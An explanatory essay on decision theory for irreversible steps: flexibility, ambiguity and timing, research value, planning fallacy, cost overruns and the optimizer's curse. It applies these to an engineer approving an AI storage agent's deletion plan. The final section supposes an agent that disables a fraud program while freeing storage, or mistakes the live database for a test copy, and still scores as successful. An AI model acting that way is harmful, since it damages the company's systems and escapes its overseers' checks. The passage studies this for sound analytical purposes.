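An engineer may be willing to pay for the archive even when unable to name a reason for wanting the records back. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) offers a way to interpret such choices. It studies preferences between *menus*, sets of options from which a person will later pick one. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001), which extends Kreps's theory, gives the example of someone choosing now between menus for a dinner several months away. If she knew she would want fish, a menu of fish and steak would be worth no more to her than fish alone. If she strictly prefers a menu with both dishes to either one alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

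Kreps proved that, under weak assumptions, a person who values flexibility chooses as if the value of a menu *x* were

*V*(*x*) = the sum over all *s* of the maximum of *U*(*b*, *s*) over the options *b* in *x*

Each state *s* is a possible set of future preferences, and *U*(*b*, *s*) is the value of option *b* under those preferences. She acts as if she will learn which *s* she has and then take the best option left. She doesn't need a list of these states, because the theorist infers them from her choices. The archive is a menu with two options, restoring the records or letting them expire, whereas deletion only allows the records to be lost. If she pays 2 for the archive, she acts as if there were some future state in which she would want to restore the records.

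Kreps's *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992) applies the theory to people who know that their list of what could happen is incomplete. Kreps proposed recognising such a person by asking "how much flexibility he wishes to preserve in the future" (quoted by Dekel and colleagues).

The original theory often cannot determine which future states a person has in mind. Suppose she chooses among menus made up of one, two or three of the same three dishes, and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. She might expect to be in one of three moods, with a different dish worth 1 in each mood and the others worth nothing. Or each mood could make one dish worth 2, another 1 and the third nothing, with each dish taking each value in one of the moods. If a menu's score is the value of its best dish in each mood, added across the three moods, menus of one, two and three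 dishes score 1, 2 and 3 on the first account and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. Both accounts fit her choices because longer menus score higher on each.

In their later paper, Dekel and colleagues solved this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose the menu already contains the first dish and a coin toss between the other two. Adding a coin toss between the first and second dishes has no value on the first account, but on the second account it raises the menu's score from 4.5 to 5 if the places change in the right order. Dekel and colleagues proved that such choices reveal an essentially unique set of future preferences, provided each preference obeys expected utility theory. The size of the set measures how uncertain the person is about the future. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer fewer options, perhaps because they fear temptation. They leave open whether the person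 foresees the future states or merely behaves as if she did.

The theory describes what the engineer expects but gives an approver no evidence that the engineer is right. She cannot justify the archive to the planner by pointing out that she is willing to pay for it. But if several experienced colleagues would all pay to keep the old records and none could say why, that might be a sign that they had needed such records before.

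### Limits of the two rules

Surprises can be good. In *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, Grant and Quiggin (2014) contrast areas where surprises are unfavourable, such as poorly understood health risks, with scientific research, which aims to discover things that nobody knew. For research, they propose almost the opposite rule. A funder sets a research budget and chooses the most promising research project over a safe development project, as long as the research project looks worse by no more than the budget. This rule does better than always choosing the safe project if unexpected discoveries are worth more than the budget on average and tend to be larger in the projects that look more promising. An approver therefore needs to know whether surprises in her field are usually good or bad.

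For cases where nobody can quantify the chance of a surprise, the 2014 paper also includes a preference more extreme than few approvers would want to adopt. Grant and Quiggin derive versions of their precautionary rules from a set of axioms, one of which ranks any plan open to an unforeseen bad outcome below the certainty of the worst foreseen outcome. If −100 is the worst result on the engineer's list, she would rather accept it for certain than choose such a plan, however unlikely the unforeseen outcome is. This holds even if the plan could also bring an unforeseen benefit.

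There may be no secure option. Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, because both carry risks. Grant and Quiggin reply that their rules apply only where a secure option exists, and concede that without one the principle might rule out every choice. Even refusing both of the agent's plans is not secure if the live database is open to a kind of theft nobody has considered.

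The secure option need not be the existing policy. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that business as usual exposes the world to severe and unpredictable climate change, whereas economists understand the cost of cutting emissions fairly well. He estimates that a 90% cut by 2050 would cost about 3% of national income. He therefore treats stabilising greenhouse gases, at a level such as 450 parts per million, as the secure option. If the climate then responded worse than expected, governments could fall back on a crash programme of emission cuts, tree planting and perhaps reflective particles in the stratosphere. He thinks this might bring the effective concentration down to around 350. With a target much above 450, the same measures would not be enough. But he also warns that these measures could have unforeseen side effects, so they may not limit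 the loss as a fallback should.

The engineer also can't infer the size of the loss from past surprises. She can compare the archive with refusal without knowing it, as long as someone would notice a surprise in time, because the limit of 8/13 depends only on what happens if she archives the records. But she needs it to compare the archive with deletion. If a surprise after deletion would leave the company at −*L*, the archive is better when π is above 2/(*L* − 3). That threshold is 29% if *L* is 10, about 2% if it is 100 and 0.2% if it is 1,000. The modified rule excludes outright deletion in all three cases. If bad surprises followed only one deletion in a hundred and left the company at −10, an engineer who obeyed the rule would be about 1.9 units worse off on average each time than one who deleted the records.

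## When distrust of the model favours the permanent step

In the storage example, the less the engineer trusts the forecast, the worse deletion looks compared with archiving. Economists who study the timing of irreversible acts have shown that distrust can also favour the permanent step. Under maxmin, which values each plan by the least favourable plausible model, ambiguity makes people postpone some permanent steps and take others sooner. It can also change how much evidence they gather before acting.

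### The patent and the job offer

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider a firm that must build a factory to use a patent. The factory is useless for anything else, so the firm can never recover its cost. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 50 this year. Next year it earns 160 in a boom or 20 in a slump. If the firm waits a year, it builds only in a boom. With *p* as the chance of a boom, and ignoring interest, the two plans are worth:

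- Build now: 50 − 100 + 20 + 140*p* = 140*p* − 30
- Wait: 60*p*

If *p* is 0.5, building now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 30, so the firm should build. But if the firm considers every *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, maxmin uses 0.3. Building is then worth 12 and waiting 18, so the firm waits. A lower *p* reduces the value of building more than the value of waiting because the firm loses money in a slump only if it has already built.

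An increase in ordinary risk also delays the factory, but for a different reason. Suppose *p* is known to be 0.5 and next year's earnings spread out to either 190 or −10. Building now is still worth 40, but the value of waiting rises to 45, because a firm that waits can collect the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. The added risk raises the patent's value from 40 to 45, whereas ambiguity reduced it from 40 to 18.

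A year earlier, Nishimura and Ozaki (2001), in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, found that ambiguity hastens a different commitment. An unemployed worker must decide when to stop looking and accept a job offer. If wages become more spread out around the same average, she holds out for a higher wage, since she can turn down the bad offers. But if she becomes less confident about what the wages are, she settles for a lower wage and accepts a job sooner. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2019) explains that such results usually arise because ambiguity lowers the worst-case value of waiting but not the payoff from stopping. The worker knows what her current offer pays but not what later offers will pay.

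### Whether acting ends the uncertainty

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, working paper 2004, published 2011) reconciles the two results. Which result holds depends on whether the person is more uncertain about the consequences of acting or of waiting.

In their three-period example, an investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 at the start. In each of the next two periods, the value rises or falls by half. Investing at the start would lose 45. After one rise the project is worth 150, for a profit of 5, and after two rises it is worth 225, for a profit of 80. In every other case it is worth less than it costs. The investor is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.2, so a payoff one period away counts for a fifth as much as one received now.

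Suppose the value has risen once. An investor who puts the chance of another rise at a half values waiting at 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8. An ambiguity-averse investor who thinks the chance could be either a half or a quarter uses the quarter and values waiting at 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4.

| Investor | Invest after one rise | Wait for a second rise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 8 | Wait |
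| Ambiguity-averse | 5 | 4 | Invest |

The ambiguity-averse investor commits a period earlier, taking the 5 because she has little faith in the 80. She does so even though she values the whole opportunity less from the start, at 0.25 compared with 0.8.

Both investors value immediate investment at 5 because the example assumes that a project valued at 150 is worth exactly 150 to whoever invests in it. If that figure were only a forecast of profits that might come to 200 or 100, with the same doubtful odds, the expected value under the worst odds would be 125. Investing would then lose 20 on average, and the ambiguity-averse investor would wait.

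Miao and Wang also solve a version with no final period, in which the investor gives a weight of 1 − ε to a reference distribution and ε to the worst possible result. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the reference distribution is uniform between 0 and 100, with a new draw each period. If the investor pays 50 for a single prize, then by their equations she should accept any prize above 76 when ε is 0, and any above about 75 when ε is 10%. Now suppose she instead pays 500 for a business that earns a profit drawn this way each period, and she sees the current profit before buying. She still buys above 76 when ε is 0, but when ε is 10% she waits for a profit of about 96, because doubt about all the later profits lowers the value of the business much more than it lowers the value of waiting.

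The same reasoning applies to closing a business. A firm that knows what its assets would sell for will close sooner if it becomes more ambiguous whether demand will recover. If the sale price becomes more ambiguous instead, the firm stays open longer. When both are ambiguous, the timing depends on which is more so.

Deleting the customer records resembles building the factory, because the engineer's doubt is mainly about the permanent plan. Climate policy may be closer to the job offer. Asano (2008), in *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity*, considers a government choosing when to adopt a permanent policy that ends emissions of a pollutant. The more ambiguous the pollutant's future social cost, the sooner the government should adopt the policy, whereas in an earlier model by the economist Robert Pindyck, greater risk delays adoption. But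 Asano assumes the policy's cost is known. If it were as uncertain as the damage, the argument for acting sooner would be much weaker.

All these results assume that people consider only the worst case. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) notes that this assumption is standard in models of investment, but that empirical studies have found investors with very different attitudes, including some who seek out ambiguity.

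### Evidence from students and executives

Two empirical studies fit the job-offer pattern. Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2014), in *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity*, had 44 students at Osaka University play a search game of up to 20 rounds. In each round a computer offered between 1 and 3,000 points, worth a yen each if that game was chosen for payment. Students could accept the offer and stop, or reject it permanently and continue. In some games they knew that every number was equally likely. In others they knew only the minimum and maximum, although the computer drew the numbers in the same way.

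The students searched for an average of 6.81 rounds when they knew the odds and 5.63 when they did not. The evidence that they lowered their standards when they did not know the odds is weaker. When Asano and colleagues asked them to name in advance the lowest offer they would accept in each round, the answers barely differed between the two conditions. A clear difference appeared only among students whose stated limits matched their actual choices, and they made up fewer than half of the students in each condition.

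Executives face a similar choice with stock options, which let them buy their company's shares at a fixed price. They can't undo exercising an option, but if they then sell the shares, they know what they have earned. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack (2014) analysed 63,244 exercises by 19,192 employees of 3,006 firms in records from 1996 to 2013. For each of about 2.1 million months in which an employee held a profitable, exercisable option, they recorded the fraction of it that the employee exercised.

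The measure of risk was the volatility of the share price. The measure of ambiguity was how much the probability of a poor return varied from day to day within a month, with each day's probability estimated from price changes over five-minute intervals. The two measures were only weakly correlated, at 0.19.

Executives exercised an average of 2.54% of an option grant per month. The rate was about 0.18 percentage points lower when expected volatility was one standard deviation higher, and about 0.07 points higher when expected ambiguity was one standard deviation higher. Both signs match the theory's predictions, and they held when Izhakian and Yermack looked only at chief executives or used earlier values of the two measures. But the effect of ambiguity is small, about 3% of the average rate, so the evidence supports its direction better than its importance. The ambiguity measure also describes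 share prices rather than what executives believed.

### Gathering evidence before a permanent step

An approver who distrusts a forecast can often pay for more evidence. Economists at Heidelberg University found that whether the most cautious approver buys the most evidence depends on what she can do with the results. *Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth, 2015) compares, in two stylised cases, a regulator who maximises expected value with one who uses maxmin.

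The first case is based on a 2011 outbreak of food poisoning in Europe, when officials blamed Spanish cucumbers for an infection that probably came from German bean sprouts. The regulator must ban one of the two foods. Banning the right one is worth €500 million and banning the wrong one costs €500 million. In the second case, the regulator must approve or refuse a new pesticide. Approval is worth $500 million if the pesticide is harmless and costs $500 million if it is harmful, while refusal is worth 0 either way. The expected-value regulator gives each possibility a 50% chance, and the maxmin regulator considers probabilities from 37.5% to 62.5%. The table shows the value of research minus its cost, in millions.

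| Precision of research | Food, expected value | Food, maxmin | Pesticide, expected value | Pesticide, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 261 | 197 | 103 | 48 |
| Medium | 322 | 295 | 106 | 46 |
| High | 310 | 299 | 73 | 11 |

Maxmin leads the food regulator to buy more precise research (high instead of medium) and the pesticide regulator to buy less precise research (low instead of medium). Heyen and colleagues identify two opposing effects. *Precautionary learning* increases the demand for research, because precise results narrow the range of models, which is most useful to someone who judges by the worst of them. *Research pessimism* reduces it. In the pesticide regulator's worst model, the product is probably harmful, so the research will probably lead to a refusal, which is worth 0 and which she could have issued without the research. This effect doesn't arise for the food regulator,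 because discovering that either food is to blame is equally valuable.

The figures are invented and some of the gaps are tiny, but Heyen and colleagues prove that the effects appear more generally in their model. They suggest that one body could decide how much research to do and another could make the final decision, so that pessimism about the product doesn't also reduce the research.

Distrust of the model makes a check more valuable to the engineer. Suppose she could pay for a perfect check of whether anyone will need the records, and would refuse both plans if someone will. With an average *e* of 1.9%, deletion without the check is worth 7.9 and the check raises this to 9.8, so she should pay up to 1.9 for it. Under maxmin with *e* up to 10%, her best plan without the check is the archive, at 4.8, and with the check she can count on 9.0, so she should pay up to 4.2. The check is worth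 more under maxmin because it may allow a profitable deletion that she would otherwise have rejected, whereas at 1.9% she would have deleted the records anyway.

Real checks are noisier than this. In *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns*, Epstein and Ji (2017) let a player pay to sample from an unknown urn before she chooses between it and an urn with known odds. She knows how strongly the unknown urn is biased, but not towards which colour. If her ambiguity is above a certain level, she should bet on the known urn without sampling, whereas someone who simply thought the two biases equally likely would always sample for at least a short time. Below that level, according to *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), more ambiguity makes the player sample for longer, so distrust increases the demand for evidence only up to that level.

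Epstein and Ji give two reasons for the refusal. When an urn is very ambiguous, she needs a long run of evidence before she would bet on it, so a short sample is useless to her. She also expects to learn slowly. If the sample so far suggests that the urn favours red, her worst case is that it favours blue, and then the next draws will probably make the evidence less clear. Critics of maxmin commonly objected that it could lead people to refuse *free* information, but here she has to pay for information, and declining it can be reasonable. *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) finds something similar for an ambiguity-averse program that learns by trial and error. As ambiguity increases, the program tries fewer new actions and stays closer to the one that currently looks best.

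Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) show in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* how the same person can decide too slowly in one situation and too quickly in another. In one of their examples, the head of a biotechnology company looks for proof that a drug works. Proof may arrive at any time, but only if the drug works. She pays for the search as long as it continues, and must eventually make an irreversible choice to launch the drug or abandon it.

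A simple version shows what goes wrong. Suppose the right decision is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Each round of tests costs 1 and has a 50% chance of proving that a working drug works. She plans to run up to four rounds and then abandon the drug if she has no proof:

| Value of the rest of the plan | Drug works | Drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7.5 | 6 |
| After three failed rounds | 4 | 9 |

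At the start, her worst case is that the drug doesn't work and the tests waste money. After three failures, her worst case is that the drug does work and she is about to abandon it. She is therefore inclined to run another round when she reaches the point where she had planned to stop, and she may continue well after someone who assigned a single probability to the drug working would have given up.

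If she foresees that her worst case will change, she has a reason to stop before it does. Auster and colleagues find that modest ambiguity leads her to test too much, while high ambiguity can lead her to abandon the search early, at a partly random time. With enough ambiguity, she spends longer looking for proof when the drug is less likely to work.

Distrust of the model favours the permanent step only when each possible truth favours a different action. This doesn't happen in the storage example, where the engineer's worst-case model stays the same. An approver should expect the problem when approval and refusal could both be serious mistakes, as with a drug. A binding limit on the number of tests would prevent the approver from running too many, and from deciding too early to avoid doing so.

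### When better science is on the way

The prospect of learning more can favour the harder-to-reverse course even for someone who faces no ambiguity. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, imagine a society that consumes something that may prove toxic, such as fuel that emits carbon dioxide. The damage depends on the total that builds up over two periods. They compare two societies that face the same risk, except that in one, scientists will learn more about the damage before the second period. They ask which should consume less in the first period.

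The answer depends on two properties of the function *v* that converts consumption into utility. *Absolute risk aversion*, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly people dislike risk. *Absolute prudence*, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a risk to their future income makes them save in advance. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues solve, the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention if and only if

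*P* > 2*A*

The prospect of news affects current consumption in two ways. Society will be able to adapt its later consumption to what scientists find, so it can expect to be better off later and has less reason to hold back now. The strength of this effect depends on *A*. But adapting also makes future consumption less predictable, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now. The strength of this second effect depends on *P*.

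This condition is hard to meet. For the commonly used utility functions with constant *relative* risk aversion γ, *A* is γ/*x* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*x*, where *x* is consumption, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Someone with γ equal to 1 would be indifferent between keeping 100 and taking an even chance of 50 or 200. In this model, anyone more risk-averse than that should consume more of the suspect product today when better science is coming. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100.

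They also consider a society that can't remove the substance faster than it naturally decays, which has a further reason for restraint because it may later want to remove more than it can. In their numerical example with γ at 0.5, expecting informative research reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this limit and to below 2 with it. With γ at 2, the two considerations conflict, and more information can move consumption either way. The limit on reversal always favours caution in these cases, but not always strongly enough to outweigh the other consideration. Expecting to know more next year is therefore not, by itself, a reason either to hold back or to proceed.

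### Comparing the disagreement on each side

An approver can apply Miao and Wang's insight without solving their equations. She lists the models she takes seriously and calculates the value of acting and of holding back under each. She then calculates how far each option's value falls from her best estimate to its worst case. Under maxmin, distrust changes her choice if the value of the option that looks better on her best estimate falls further than the other's by more than its original lead.

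Suppose the engineer knows from the company's disposal of many similar batches that *e* is 4%. With *d* at 0.8, deletion is worth 5.6 and the archive 6.7. But the archive is on an old server, and a theft would mean a further loss of 100. Her security advisers' estimates of the chance of a theft within the 90 days range from 0 to 3%, and her best estimate is 1%.

| Plan | Best estimate | Worst case | Fall |
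|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Archive | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Her best estimate narrowly favours the archive, but maxmin selects deletion, the permanent plan, because the models disagree only about the archive. If the advisers agreed on 1% but her models of *e* ranged from 1% to 10%, maxmin would favour the archive, by 3.8 to −1.

The comparison is fair only if the engineer has examined both plans equally closely. A planner who wants the deletion could submit five scenarios for a theft but a single confident figure for the chance that somebody will need the records. The archive would seem the more ambiguous plan because the planner had studied its dangers more closely. Before the engineer relies on the spread, she should also ask for the least favourable credible estimate of *e*.

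## What the record of past forecasts shows

The engineer has so far had to guess how wrong the agent's forecast might be. Researchers have compared thousands of forecasts with the outcomes, and many of these comparisons show that planners expected too much of their own plans. An approver choosing between two plans also needs to know whether this optimism affects both equally.

### The planning fallacy

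In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for people's confidence that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested for it among students at a Canadian university. In their first study they telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked each when they would submit it.

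| Question | Average prediction (days) | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything goes as well as it possibly could | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| If everything goes as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 | 49% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. About half the students missed even the date they gave for the worst case. An engineer who uses maxmin would therefore get little protection if she took her worst case from the planner.

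Students who expected to take longer still tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77). A planner's forecasts can be too optimistic on average and still put the plans in roughly the right order.

In another study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned possible obstacles. On average they were 84% sure they would finish on time, and 44% did. They could remember earlier projects that had run late, but they explained those delays by more temporary and specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness.

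Buehler and colleagues also found a way to remove the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. When students simply predicted when they would finish, their predictions were 1.3 days too early on average. Recalling how close to deadlines they usually finished made little difference. But when students also had to describe how this exercise could end up like the earlier ones, the average bias fell to 0.1 days.

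The typical error was no smaller with this procedure (1.9 days) than without it (1.8 days), because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early. An approver who makes a planner do the same exercise can correct the average forecast, but will be no better at spotting a forecast that is badly wrong.

### The costs and benefits of large projects

The best-known data on large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who has spent decades comparing their budgets with their final costs. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) covers 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. It compares actual costs, with inflation removed, with the estimates at the final decision to build. The table shows eight of the 23 types.

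| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

About half of the projects (5,596) cost more than estimated, so the typical budget was fairly accurate. The averages are high because some projects went far over budget. Among IT projects, 18% ran more than 50% over. If the other 82% came in on budget on average, that 18% must have cost about five times their estimates on average. An approver who judged planners by their typical project would miss most of the risk of overruns.

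To describe the extreme overruns, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a *Pareto distribution*. Under this distribution, if some projects reach a given cost in the tail, the share of them that go on to reach *k* times that cost is

*k*^(−α)

where a lower α means a thicker tail. They estimate α at 2.63 for the four project types built from repeated standard units (solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines) and at 0.97 for the other 19. When a project made of standard units reaches a given cost in the tail, it has about a one in six chance of doubling it. For the other projects the chance is about a half.

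With α at 1 or below, the fitted distribution has no finite average, so the average of past overruns need not settle down as data accumulate. This is true of the curve but not of real projects, whose funders run out of money or patience before the cost becomes infinite. The estimate of 0.97 is also very close to 1, and just over half of the projects it describes are IT projects. Still, it seems safe to conclude that for most kinds of project the worst overrun so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. The record may also make planners look more accurate than they are, because organisations that keep good data and share them are probably better managed than most.

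Cost overruns can vary widely within one type of project, such as the Olympic Games. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) lists overruns from 2%, for Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018, to 720% for Montreal in 1976. Montreal's mayor had said that the Games "can no more have a deficit than a man can have a baby". The city took 30 years to pay off the debt, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024). The study also notes that a host cannot delay the Games or reduce their scope to save money, as is common in other large projects.

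Benefits also tend to fall short of forecasts. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) covers 2,062 infrastructure projects. On average, they cost 39% more than forecast and were used 10% less than forecast in their first year. Rail projects cost 40% more and carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast.

*A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) repeats Flyvbjerg's rule of thumb that about one megaproject in ten keeps to its budget, one in ten finishes on time and one in ten delivers the promised benefits, so about one in a thousand does all three. Multiplying the rates assumes that the three outcomes are independent, but delay usually adds to cost, so the true share is probably higher. The rule applies only to the very largest projects, since about half of the 11,011 projects kept to their budgets.

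### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulties could be a good thing. In a 1967 book about 11 development projects, he argued that planners underestimate both the problems ahead and their own ability to solve them. If they foresaw the problems, they would never start. Once they are stuck with a project, they find solutions they could not have imagined beforehand. Hirschman called this the *Hiding Hand*. His idea is partly an argument for irreversible plans, because a team that could easily withdraw might do so instead of solving the problem.

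Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reasoned that if Hirschman was right about the typical project, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. Across 327 projects with data on both, costs averaged 53% above forecast and benefits 11% below. Hirschman's pattern appeared in 22% of the projects and the opposite pattern in 78%. One of the 22% was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had benefits 90% above forecast. Cost overruns did not shrink between 1927 and 2011, so planners do not seem to have learned from experience.

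Measuring first-year use could miss creativity whose benefits take longer to appear, though where later figures existed, projects that started below forecast usually stayed below. A bigger limitation is that the test compares results with forecasts, not benefits with costs. Suppose planners expect a project to return 2 for every 1 they spend. With average forecast errors, it would return 1.78 for 1.53 spent and still be worth building. Many projects that fell short of their forecasts may also have been worth building.

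Replying to three critics in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) says his main question was whether Hirschman's pattern is typical, as Hirschman had claimed. The data count heavily against that claim. But they don't show whether teams that cannot withdraw solve more problems than teams that can, so an approver can't use them to estimate how much creativity might be lost by letting the team withdraw.

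### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased planner will tend to overrate the plan he submits if he compares several and picks the one that looks best. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof.

Each plan has a true value *v* and an estimate *V* that is right on average. Let *a* be the plan with the highest estimate and *b* the plan that is truly best. Then

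*V*ₐ − *v*ₐ ≥ *V*ₐ − *v*_b ≥ *V*_b − *v*_b

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *a*, and the second because *a* has the higher estimate. The expression on the right is the error in the estimate for *b*, which averages zero because the errors don't affect which plan is truly best. The expression on the left is the disappointment from choosing *a*, so it must average zero or more.

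The disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good, because the winner is then the plan with the largest error. Suppose there are ten such plans, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each error has a 0.933 chance of falling below about 1.5, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The largest error is therefore about as likely as not to exceed 1.5, and its average is 1.54. With three plans the average is 0.85, and with two it is 0.56.

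Suppose the storage agent drafts ten clean-up plans, each worth 5, and estimates their values with errors that have a standard deviation of 3. If it submits the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 9.6 on average. The engineer sees only that plan, so she should ask how many others the agent considered.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the plans' true values differ, because the best plan is then chosen more often. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to a simulation error. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all ten of the agent's plans rest on the same wrong price for storage, every estimate is too high, but the mistake has less influence on which plan is chosen because it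 raises them all together.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and pull it towards what such plans are usually worth. If the true values of similar plans have mean *m* and variance τ², and the estimate's error has variance σ², the corrected value in the normal case is

*m* + (*V* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the true values of similar plans average 5, with a standard deviation of 3, and the estimate's errors also have a standard deviation of 3. The correction halves the distance from the average, so an estimate of 9.6 becomes 7.3. This removes the curse because the corrected value is the average true value of plans with that estimate, so choosing among plans by their estimates adds no further bias. A statistician recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he and his co-authors published much the same analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and that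 almost nobody noticed.

The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one plan is forecast to yield 10, with an error of 6, and another 8, with an error of 1. With the same figures for similar plans, the correction lowers the first forecast to 6.0 and the second to 7.7. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites 2012 work by Denrell and Liu showing that when estimates differ enough in reliability, picking the highest can lead predictably to the wrong option. The correction therefore favours either the archive or deletion, depending on which one's results the engineer can forecast more reliably.

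Ben-Haim questions where the engineer would get the probability distributions this correction needs. If she wrongly believed that similar plans averaged 7, she would lower the promised 9.6 only to 8.3. His alternative doesn't need these distributions. She first decides what result she would accept, then chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error, relative to the reliability of its estimate, before it falls short of that result. In the example with promises of 10 and 8, she would choose the plan with the more reliable estimate unless she required a result above 7.6.

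### How well AI agents predict their own success

An AI agent can learn from its own successes and failures and check its forecasts against them. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked an agent running on the language model Qwen2.5-7B to state before each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld, text adventure games and shopping on a simulated website.

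On the chores, the untrained agent's *calibration error*, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it succeeded, was 0.42. That would be like announcing 80% confidence and succeeding 38% of the time. Hathidara then had the agent attempt each task six times, and scored every confidence statement *c* by

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score falls by (*c* − *p*)² as *c* moves away from *p*, so the agent does best by stating the true chance. Training on this score reduced the calibration error to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks.

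In separate training on recorded attempts, Hathidara measured how often the agent was more confident in a step from a successful attempt than in a step from a failed one. Guessing would give 50%. The untrained agent scored between 46% and 58% on the three kinds of task, and the trained agent scored between 68% and 85%. Part of the gain came from the agent's confidence reflecting how far it had got in the task. A formula that used only the step number and output length scored between 79% and 86%. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained agent still scored between 63% and 81%.

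The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling which attempts would fail at a task it sometimes completed. Its confidence would help the engineer sort routine requests from difficult ones, but it might not warn her that the agent has mistaken the live database for the test copy this time. The score also rewards the agent only for predicting whether it completes the task, so an agent that freed the storage space and disabled the fraud program would count as having succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and the figures may not apply to the much stronger models that companies now use.

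An agent can also predict correctly and still choose a bad action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, yet chose to move that way. An approver who checks an agent's forecast therefore still has to check the command the agent is about to run.

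### Small errors that reverse a ranking

Better prediction does not ensure better choices. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a world model with arbitrarily small prediction error can still rank two actions in the wrong order. It also proves that a model can be completely wrong about what happens next and still value every plan correctly, if its errors concern things that don't affect the plans' value.

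In the storage example, with *d* at 0.8, deletion is better than the archive by 2 − 78*e*. If the agent's world model estimates *e* at 2%, deletion appears better by 0.44. If the true value is 3%, the archive is better by 0.34, so an error of one percentage point reverses the order.

That mistake does little harm because the plans are nearly tied. Zhu and colleagues' main theorem limits the loss from following the wrong ranking to the combined errors in the two plans' estimated values. But a small error in a probability can produce a large error in a value when the possible loss is large. Suppose a wrong deletion caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100. If the world model gave this no chance and the true chance was one in a thousand, the error would cancel the entire expected gain of 10.

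Errors also build up over a sequence of steps. Suppose each step can gain at most 1 and the world model misjudges the probabilities of the next state by up to one percentage point. According to a formula in *Dual-Frontier*, the model's estimate of an action's value could be wrong by up to 0.45 with ten steps left and 1.9 with twenty, so doubling the length of a plan roughly quadruples the possible error.

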